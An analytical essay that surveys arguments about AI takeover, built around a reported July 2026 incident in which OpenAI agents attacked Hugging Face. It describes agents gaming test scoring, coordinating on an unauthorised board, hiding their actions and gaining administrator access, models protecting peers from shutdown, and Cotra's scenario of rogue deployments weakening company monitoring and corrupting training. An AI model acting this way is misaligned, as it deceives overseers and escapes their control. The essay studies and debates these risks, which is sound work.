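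Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky used, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. She called it a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one we will get, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but the company still had around a billion users in September. This fits Karnofsky's expectation that scattered incidents would not make the world stop using AI, although investigators published a detailed account within weeks.

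### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate. Readers asked why the AIs would do so, since even small differences in their goals might set them against each other. He replied that the question was outside the scope of his essay and had no clear answer, but that similar training made shared goals reasonably likely.

In experiments, pairs of copies often cooperate well. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues had copies of the same model play one-round games without communicating. A score of 0 matched the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, and 1 was the best joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of two-player game. Several smaller models did badly when the two copies had to choose different actions, because copies that reason alike tend to make the same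 choice. In games between small teams, with three possible actions, most models scored below 0. The two leading models might do better in teams, but they played only in pairs because team games cost too much to run.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They told each model how similar the other player was to it. Six of the models always betrayed at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and stopped cooperating as similarity rose further.

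Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, and the mathematics in the same paper suggests one reason. Let *b* be the probability that another player would change its choice in the same way as you, and *n* the number of players. At equilibrium, each player's result can fall short of the best shared result by at most a fraction 1 − *b*^(*n*−1) of the range of possible payoffs. For exact copies, *b* is 1, so there is no shortfall however many there are. If *b* is 0.99, the maximum shortfall is 1% for two players but 63% for 101. These are worst cases, but they mean that small differences between copies, such as different instructions, could matter far more among millions than between two.

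Real copies could talk to each other, which ought to help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes AI sellers that began fixing prices almost immediately when they had a private channel, and still matched prices without one. But when Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible versions of the same task, they sabotaged one another's work. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game, with consistently bad results.

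AIs have also shown signs of solidarity. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

Much therefore depends on where a hostile goal comes from. If it comes from training, every copy of the model may have it, and Amodei's worry about correlated failure applies in full. If it comes from one copy's instructions or experiences, most of the others won't share it. If 1% of Karnofsky's 320 million copies turned hostile and the rest stayed loyal, the 3.2 million hostile copies would face 99 times as many loyal ones, plus the human population, so the human side would have the advantage in numbers.

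Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied in a 2023 discussion, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, that a takeover might need little coordination. The Spanish conquistadors took over large parts of the Americas while fighting each other. Their success shows that a divided side can win, but Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies against the Aztecs. A small faction of AIs would probably need allies too, either people or other AIs.

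## The view that AI gains power because people come to depend on it

People could also help AIs gain power without intending to. Companies, governments and armed forces already use AI for ordinary work. Some writers think that if they came to rely on it for nearly everything, AI would end up with enormous power without anyone giving it a weapon. These writers disagree about whether the AI would have to be hostile. Ajeya Cotra describes hidden agents taking advantage of people's reliance, while in "gradual disempowerment", the other main account, every AI may be doing exactly what its users asked.

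### From one company to governments

Cotra works at METR, a research group that assesses risks from advanced AI. In August 2026, after helping investigate the attack on Hugging Face, she published a sequence of events through which a similar incident could lead to a takeover.

The scenario starts with a rogue deployment, meaning copies of an AI that run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Ajeya Cotra worries most about one inside the company that developed the model, where compute is plentiful and new models appear every few weeks. In her Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra*, she imagined 100, 1,000 or maybe 10,000 such agents. If OpenAI had enough hardware at the end of 2025 to run about 13 million digital workers, 10,000 agents would need less than 0.1% of it.

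The agents then gain influence over the company. They could recruit each new model or corrupt its training so that it favoured them, and they could weaken the company's monitoring. Meanwhile, the staff would hand more and more research to AI to go faster. They would assign most of this work to models the agents had already influenced, so the agents wouldn't have to seize it. Eventually the agents could control the company and the development of its later models.

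*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes Cotra as writing that by then, governments and militaries "may fully depend on these systems", which would make it possible to seize hard power.

An earlier post, Planned Obsolescence's *could a company overpower nations*, explains why she expects such complete dependence. It argues that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already need it to find and fix software flaws as fast as other AIs can discover them. Auditors may need it to spot fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow. Eventually, every country's military would rely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. If the American and Chinese systems were both misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed.

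Cotra describes in some detail how agents might take over one company, but she covers the last step, from there to the armed forces, in a sentence and a link. The earlier post is also largely about a different danger, that the company's own leaders could train a dominant AI to obey them instead of the law. She proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking both. The first rule would reduce a company's lead over everyone else, but it wouldn't protect customers from a misaligned model, because they would all be buying that model.

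### What Cotra expects within six months

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports Cotra's impression that the July incident went more than half of the way to a complete AI takeover. She was comparing the incident with earlier cheating, not estimating the probability of a takeover. Six months before, researchers had seen single agents tamper with their own tests. In July, far more agents took part, and they cooperated, pursued longer-term goals and tried to cover up what they had done.

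These facts all describe how the agents behaved. They don't measure how close the agents came to controlling a government, and there is no agreed scale for how close an AI is to a takeover. The figure is best read as a well-informed investigator's impression.

Her six-month forecast is that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be capable of establishing a hidden and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. She did not predict that they would do so, or that a takeover would happen, by then. She thinks it plausible that a rogue deployment could eventually lead to a takeover, but gave no date for one. In the interview she added that the forecast assumes no dramatic improvement in security, and that the capability might exist already.

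How much further a rogue deployment could get depends on whether anyone noticed it. Cotra points out that AI agents make many careless mistakes, so staff could easily mistake sabotage for ordinary sloppiness. Her team relied on an OpenAI model to read the July transcripts and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. But OpenAI's security staff quickly shut down the agents that had gained administrator access to one of its clusters, because those agents made no effort to hide. Cotra thinks agents that paid more attention to humans would have been harder to catch. That seems likely, but the July agents hardly thought about people, so they provide little direct evidence of how well such agents would hide.

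If the staff had a 10% chance of finding the deployment each month, it would have about a 28% chance of staying undetected for a year and an 8% chance for two years. Cotra's argument therefore requires the chance of discovery to start very low or to fall as the agents recruit better models. She expects it to fall because each new model could help hide the deployment better. But the company's monitoring tools would also be improving, unless the rogue agents had compromised them.

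### Losing control without an enemy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI ever plotted against it. They say economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Labour receives around 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so businesses can't do without human workers and customers.

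Governments also need people, because they are funded by citizens' taxes and their police and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits, and with automated security forces it would have less reason to fear a mutiny or an uprising. Citizens might keep the vote but lose most of the bargaining power behind it.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in how the state is funded. Norway differs from a fully automated state, however, because it still needs its citizens to staff its army and hospitals.

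Competition pushes people to depend on AI. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide, so it will lose business. Countries face similar pressure from military rivals. AI companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying against rules that would slow them down.

Some obvious remedies would just make people dependent on something else. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would no longer need jobs, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

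People might stay comfortable, or even become richer, while losing any real say over the direction of the economy and the state. Even this would count as disempowerment if it were permanent. In a more severe outcome, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in extinction.

This argument does not depend on an AI's motives. Each AI could faithfully follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people want, so training every model to be obedient would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

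The argument has no timetable, and it requires AI to replace people in almost every role, including as soldiers and officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Voters who lost their jobs might well interrupt that advance. Employment is still largely undisturbed in 2026, so the process can't have gone very far.

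### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Two months later, he said in a series of lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would run the world much as humans do now, and that even Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip".

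Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, or significantly more if developers race ahead without precautions. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. His figures are consistent, since a 50% risk over three years works out at about 21% a year if it is spread evenly. However, they are personal judgements, with no record of past takeovers to check them against.

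Christiano's main reason is how developers train AI. Training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as helping people, and models are learning to game the scoring (*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) gives an account of the lecture). In a September statement, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), he had written that such training could in theory lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and hide their tracks in pursuit of goals connected with reward. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is not only theoretical.

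The July attack fits this explanation well, because the agents were trying to fool the scoring of a test. It is good evidence that training can produce harmful behaviour nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence that training will produce an attempt to gain lasting power, because cheating on a test is very different from trying to rule a country.

Christiano expects this so soon because AI increasingly does the work of developing AI, as he explains in passages quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He also thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

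Christiano's scenario begins much like Cotra's, with rogue agents gaining control of their own company. But in Häggström's summary (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, 2026), the agents then escape, and billions of superhuman copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet before overthrowing the US government. This scenario relies more on the AIs taking access and less on armies having become dependent on them, so its last step might still succeed if armies never came to depend on AI, while Cotra's would fail.

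### Many small decisions instead of one handoff

According to the dependence view, people put AI in charge of dangerous things through thousands of small decisions, without anyone deciding how much to hand over in total. Suppose an organisation makes 20 decisions, each of which passes a tenth of the remaining human work to AI. People then do about 12% of the original work, although no single decision looked like handing over the whole organisation.

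If people come to depend on an AI, it hardly needs to break into anything, and the other two premises about capacity also become much easier to satisfy. The AI stays in operation because switching it off would stop the payroll or the air defences. It gains physical power when people connect it to factories, vehicles and weapons for their own reasons. This route doesn't require microscopic factories or any other invention that might prove impossible.

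On this view, the intuition that danger requires a handoff is partly right, because AI gains power through human decisions that people could make differently. But promises to keep a human in charge of the final decision may not help much. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still formally make the laws but increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. A president could likewise keep sole authority to launch nuclear weapons while depending on AI for the warnings and advice behind the decision.

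### Would people object in time?

The view's weakest claim is that dependence would become irreversible before enough people objected. Some people are objecting already. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown, and Platformer lists OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive among them. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he admits that few people share his view.

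The sceptics' best reply is that complete dependence would take a long time, and people would keep learning as it developed. Steckler, who once commanded a US military attack helicopter company, doubts that the armed forces will become irreversibly reliant on AI, because they change slowly. He expects the world to become more alert to the risks in the meantime. Depending on a technology is also different from depending on one supplier. An army that needed AI could replace a model it no longer trusted, just as a country that needs electricity can replace a faulty power station.

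A strong reply from Cotra's side is that once rivals use AI to attack, no country can safely give up its own AI defences, so turning back becomes riskier as others depend more on AI. Changing suppliers helps only if another model is about as capable and doesn't share the same fault. The leading companies are only months apart today, but if AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that independent open models could help to monitor the leading ones, but she thought the open models would be too far behind to keep the leading ones in check.

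People might also object without agreeing on what was wrong. Christiano warned that an AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and spread confusion until people couldn't tell an out-of-control AI from a government abusing its powers (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He said that perhaps "our brakes are not good enough" already, and that developers should slow down now so that they can slow down later.

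A good deal therefore depends on how fast AI improves, and informed people disagree about that. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave about 14 years in which voters, officers and managers could notice that they were losing control and take some of it back. If Kokotajlo is right, they might have only a year or two, and armed forces that adopted AI at their usual pace would not yet be fully dependent on it. An AI that took over that quickly would need some other source of physical power.

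Cotra agrees that extra time would give people more chances to find a rogue deployment, but doesn't think they would necessarily succeed. Gradual disempowerment happens in plain view, but people may get used to each step before the next one comes. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the process, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. People could use these figures to see that they were becoming dependent while they could still do something about it, though a firm that cut back on AI while its rivals didn't would still lose business to them.

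## The view that physical power cannot be seized from a network

Cotra's sequence ends with AI seizing hard power from governments and armed forces that have come to depend on it. Jake Steckler, a former helicopter commander who now researches AI policy at GovAI, thinks this last step is much harder than the ones before it. In an October 2026 essay, he accepts that people should worry about agents that hack companies or escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments meant to contain them). But he doubts that these incidents, which took place inside computers, are the early stages of a military takeover, because a takeover would have to happen in the physical world.

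*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* made a similar complaint before Steckler, calling much of the discussion "highly superficial" for failing to consider practical obstacles. Steckler tries to identify those obstacles.

He starts with three conditions. An AI would have to want power, it would have to be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to let it become so. He thinks it could get the physical ability in three ways, or through some combination of them:

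- It could take over existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that the military had itself built and put under AI control.
- It could build its own weapons, in its own factories, in automated factories that it had taken over, or by persuading people to make them.
- It could get armed forces to stand down, by threatening or persuading their leaders, or by controlling something so dangerous that nobody dared to fight back.

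### Taking over existing weapons

The US armed forces have more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. They have thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Steckler points out that people operate this equipment and generally guard it, and that most of it is not connected to the internet.

As one company commander among hundreds, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Because he had to account for the equipment, his claim is good evidence of how exposed it was, though weaker evidence of how long a unit could keep fighting in those conditions, since an army also needs fuel, spare parts and working communications.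 But an AI that wanted hard power would have to do more than wear an army down. Past cyberattacks have damaged machinery, but an AI would need much more control to use a weapon than to break it.

Even drones depend on people. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) used them as a case study and found that AI does less on the battlefield than many people think. In Ukraine, every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Someone has to switch on a small drone by hand before it can fly, and crews load the larger ones onto catapults. AI helps a drone navigate and keep heading for a target the pilot has already chosen, which raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

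This may not last, because both sides in Ukraine jam the radio link between pilot and drone, which gives them a strong reason to want drones that can decide for themselves. Small, cheap drones can't yet carry enough computing power to do this well. Steckler thinks larger aircraft, such as the unmanned jets meant to fly alongside fighter planes, are probably close to being able to.

### How quickly armed forces change

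Before an AI could seize the US military's equipment from a network, the military would therefore have to replace much of it. Steckler expects change to be slow because of eight groups of barriers, including unsolved engineering problems, budget politics and soldiers' distrust of new tools.

He notes that the Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025, that some of its cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and that the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in nuclear command systems until 2019. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Even when a tool is ready, the people who need it may refuse it. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat.

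Software has spread much faster. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the campaign against Iran showed AI is now central to American warfighting. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven, a targeting platform made by Palantir. An official cited in Steckler's paper said that older image-recognition AI had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

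US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. That is about 340 a day, far below 5,000, presumably in large part because planes, crews and munitions limit how many strikes an air force can carry out. The figures support Steckler's claim that the physical part of war is hard to speed up. They also show officers relying on AI when they decide what to hit. An AI that influenced those decisions would affect the use of force without controlling any aircraft. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Steckler notes that this leaves a lot of room for argument about what is appropriate.

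Armed forces also change faster when they are frightened. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it now takes as little as two weeks. The United States used a new low-cost attack drone in combat less than a year after signing the contract for it. Steckler expects that an all-out war with a country such as China would lower most of the eight barriers, though it wouldn't quickly produce missing components or retrain a whole army. This exception is important because in Cotra's sequence, rivalry between countries makes them dependent on AI.

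Steckler's essay treats slow adoption as one reason a takeover is unlikely, but his paper recommends ways to speed adoption up. He does want to preserve testing and human authority over the use of force, which are probably the most important barriers for safety. But in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff of its testing office and 80% to its budget. A government can remove a safeguard like this much faster than it can build a fleet of autonomous aircraft.

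The slow pace of change therefore protects people most in the near term. An AI that attempted a takeover within three years, as Christiano fears, would face mostly today's tanks and helicopters, so it would depend more on building its own weapons or getting armies to surrender.

### Building new weapons

Steckler's paper gives some idea of how hard it would be to build an arsenal. The US government spends about $1 trillion a year on defence and can order weapons openly, but still struggles to make drones in large numbers. It depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and some electronic parts for motors have only two or three suppliers. Engine makers have more orders than they can easily fill because data centres use the same engines in their generators.

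Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month, which shows that a country can expand production very quickly, but it did so with government support, a willing workforce and cheap Chinese components. An AI would need many of the same parts and would also have to keep their purpose secret, which is a large extra burden.

Several of these limits are specific to the United States. One manufacturer told Steckler that making drone components there costs "literally 100 times more", because the country restricts Chinese parts in weapons, and American factory workers earn about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones. So the American experience probably makes the task look harder than it would be elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superintelligence could invent better manufacturing methods, but developing them would again run into the problem of slow experiments.

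### Making armies stand down

Guards and disconnected equipment protect less against the third route, since it works through people. The AI would have to get political or military leaders to order their forces to stand down, and the forces would have to obey. Either step could fail. Soldiers might well refuse to surrender to a machine, or doubt that the order was real. But Christiano's warning about confusion applies here, because soldiers who couldn't tell whether they were resisting an AI or their own government might not know whom to obey.

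Steckler's example of something too dangerous to resist is the American nuclear arsenal. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that US law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and argues that the use of these weapons will always ultimately depend on politics. This makes it less likely that an AI could launch them by itself, but an AI could still convince leaders that it had that ability.

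Even if an AI had such control, it might find the threat of nuclear war hard to use. A nuclear war would destroy many of the power stations and data centres it ran on and kill many of the people who maintain them. Leaders might therefore doubt that it would carry out the threat, unless they thought it didn't care about its own survival or could manage without human help.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

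In a 2025 study, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND, a research institute, asked whether an AI could kill every human being, a much more extreme outcome than defeating armies. Whether the AI could manage without people was also important in their study.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer explains how he and his colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by examining three threats that people often consider existential. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived.

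Their conclusions differed for the three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, although a nuclear war would be a catastrophe.
- **Pathogens.** They could not tell whether AI was likely to cause extinction through disease, but they could not rule it out.
- **Geoengineering**, or deliberate interference with the climate. They concluded that this could in principle threaten extinction, but that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

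The last result is less reassuring than the study's reputation suggests. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers calling geoengineering "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Vermeer says it would be very hard for an AI to cause human extinction, but "it is not absurd to say it could."

The researchers also concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human maintainers. It would need to run without them because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed. Vermeer nonetheless finds it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

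The list of requirements seems more useful than the verdicts on the three threats, because it suggests where precautions would help. If an AI needs all four, people can stop it by denying it any one of them. Operating without humans seems the furthest from what AI can do today, since people still run the power stations and chip factories.

The study's three researchers found no convincing scenario, but that doesn't show that none exists. They also judged the threats mainly one at a time, although they acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several methods, in which case no single one would have to kill everybody.

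### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question about how extinction would happen. It agreed with the researchers that an AI's capabilities matter more than its goals. But it argued that anyone who seizes power by force rarely has to kill everyone, because the rest stop resisting once they see enough strength.

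The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. It puts the dead at 1,150, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. By the same reasoning, an AI might take control of the world after killing relatively few people, or none if it won them over or paid them. Once humanity had lost control, the AI could cause extinction by any means it chose, over any period.

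This is a good reply to RAND. An AI that already ruled would not have to hide its plans or carry them out quickly. It could also keep human workers until it had machines to replace them, so it would not need to be able to survive without people at first. And humanity would already be disempowered even if the AI never killed anyone else.

But the example assumes what Steckler doubts. German troops had invaded the Netherlands before the bombers arrived, so the Dutch were surrendering to an army already there in force. Rotterdam shows how few people a conqueror with overwhelming physical power may need to kill, but not how an AI with only a network connection would get that power.

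The Observatory also objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to three methods human researchers had thought of. This is true, but it would be true of any list of methods. It is a reason to be less confident in RAND's conclusion, but it is not evidence that a fourth method exists.

### Many steps or many routes

Steckler's argument rests on the "compounding unlikelihood" of everything going the AI's way, not on any single obstacle that would stop it. Suppose a takeover required five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps were independent, so that success at one didn't change the odds of the others, the chance of completing all five would be 0.5^5, or about 3%.

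Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect many routes to the same outcome, and an AI would need only one. Suppose there were five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success. All five would fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 67%. That is more than 20 times the combined probability of Steckler's steps, even though each route is less likely to succeed than any one of those steps.

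Neither calculation is right if the steps or routes are correlated, and they almost certainly are, partly because their success depends on how capable the AI is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is very capable and has a 90% chance of success at each step, and a 50% chance that it is much weaker and has only a 10% chance at each. Each step still has a 50% chance of success overall, but the chance of completing all five is about 30%, because a very capable AI would probably get through the whole series.

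Correlation between alternative routes lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose an AI has five routes, each with a 20% chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. Now suppose every route fails if people notice the AI in time, and there is a 25% chance that they don't. If each route has an 80% chance when the AI goes unnoticed, its overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 25%.

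| | Independent | With the shared factor described above | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five necessary steps, 50% each | 3% | 30% | 50% |
| Five alternative routes, 20% each | 67% | 25% | 20% |

In the last column the order reverses, and the steps look more dangerous than the routes. All these numbers are invented, so they are not evidence of how likely a takeover is. They do show that two people could agree about the difficulty of every step or route and still disagree enormously about the overall likelihood.

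The disagreement is largely about whether the steps all depend on how capable the AI is. Steckler anticipates that people will dismiss each obstacle as something an all-powerful superintelligence could overcome. If an AI were that powerful, they would be right, and it could overcome all the obstacles. But many of his barriers, such as scarce components and congressional budgets, don't obviously become easier to overcome as an AI becomes more intelligent. On that view, the steps are closer to independent, and the probability of completing them all is small.

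*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily, by a wide variety of paths. Without that assumption, the AI's decision about whether to try becomes more complicated, because an AI that expected to fail and lose everything might have good reason not to. So if Steckler is right about the obstacles, they would also make an attempt less likely.

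Neither side has worked out its case in enough detail to put reliable numbers on it. *Takeover Not Required*, from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, concedes that the usual short sketch of the danger is as vague as people's first objections to it.

The actual structure is probably a mixture of alternative routes and conditions that apply to all of them. Steckler describes three routes to physical power, each with its own series of steps, and a wider set of shared conditions. The three premises about capacity fit this pattern too, because an AI would have to reach computers and stay in operation whichever way it tried to gain physical power. If the first premise had a 50% chance of being true, the second had a 50% chance given the first, and five independent routes to physical power then had a 20% chance each, the chance that at least one route worked would be about 67%. The total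 would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 17%.

In this example, closing off one of the five routes would lower the total only from 17% to 15%, while halving the AI's chance of staying in operation would lower it to about 8%. Guarding weapons is still worthwhile, but if there are many ways to gain physical power, making it harder for an AI to reach computers or remain on them unnoticed would probably help more.

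## The view that the danger lies in how people deploy AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want to limit what AI systems can reach, and they think fairly ordinary institutions can do it. The two computer scientists set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they reject the tendency of both enthusiasts and pessimists to treat it as something like a separate species.

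### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is how well a system can perform tasks, with power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People can now alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge, not better brains. Likewise, an AI might be excellent at bookkeeping and still be unable to transfer money because the bank requires a person's signature.

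On this account, AI systems could gain more power as they become more capable, and people could then lose control of them. Writers who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone could stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want instead to stop those capabilities from turning into power.

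They think this is possible partly because organisations extend trust gradually. They imagine a robot that someone sends to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run anything important.

Organisations also have many options between approving every action and trusting the AI completely. They can give the AI only the access its task requires, which security engineers call "least privilege". They can monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

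Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people working alone. They predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In one study they discuss, participants who were persuaded lost either nothing or a small sum, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it doesn't settle whether their prediction is right. An AI with money could also offer good wages for work that seemed harmless, and the people who accepted would think they were serving their own interests.

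Gradual trust protects people mainly when they choose to hand decisions to AI. The essay describes what a system must demonstrate before it "would be granted access to consequential decisions", but a system that finds access open, or takes it, doesn't have to demonstrate anything. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI that escapes and copies itself, and would rely on much the same defences as against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity and tougher infrastructure. They leave out military AI, so they don't address the last step in Cotra's sequence.

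### What Narayanan and Kapoor now concede

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 restatement, says that the benefits and risks of AI both arise "when AI is deployed". But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test, and the model with the largest confirmed role was one OpenAI used only for internal research.

Two months later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. These are large concessions. Extending trust to AI gradually works only if the early tests are safe, because an agent that breaks out of a test can do harm before anyone has decided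 whether to trust it.

They think the same events also suggest that people will get warnings before a catastrophe. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. But agents that hid successfully would be missing from the record, so the known cases are poor evidence of how often people would notice misbehaviour.

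In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's part in its own development to grow gradually, with no sudden start to self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society.

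Part of their evidence is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A plan to take over the world would also be open-ended. But hacking mostly involves tasks with easily checked results, where AI is improving fastest.

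Their programme also contains a tension, because they rely on slow institutions to give people time to adapt but want to speed some of them up. For example, they ask how drug testing could become faster, so that patients benefit from what AI discovers. That seems sensible for medicine, but removing a delay also leaves people less time to notice problems, so a lot depends on which delays they remove.

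### The July incident as negligence

Many security specialists attribute the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's carelessness rather than to an unusually powerful AI. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, said the "agents did exactly what they were trained to do". He said they communicated with one another because OpenAI had rewarded them for it, and that no security engineer would have let such a system run. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the attack an example of negligence.

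The security engineer Marius Horatau writes in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that engineers have struggled with sandboxes for more than 30 years. They now assume that something will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau says OpenAI should have done the same, but instead put a model trained to find and exploit security flaws in an environment not designed to hold hostile code.

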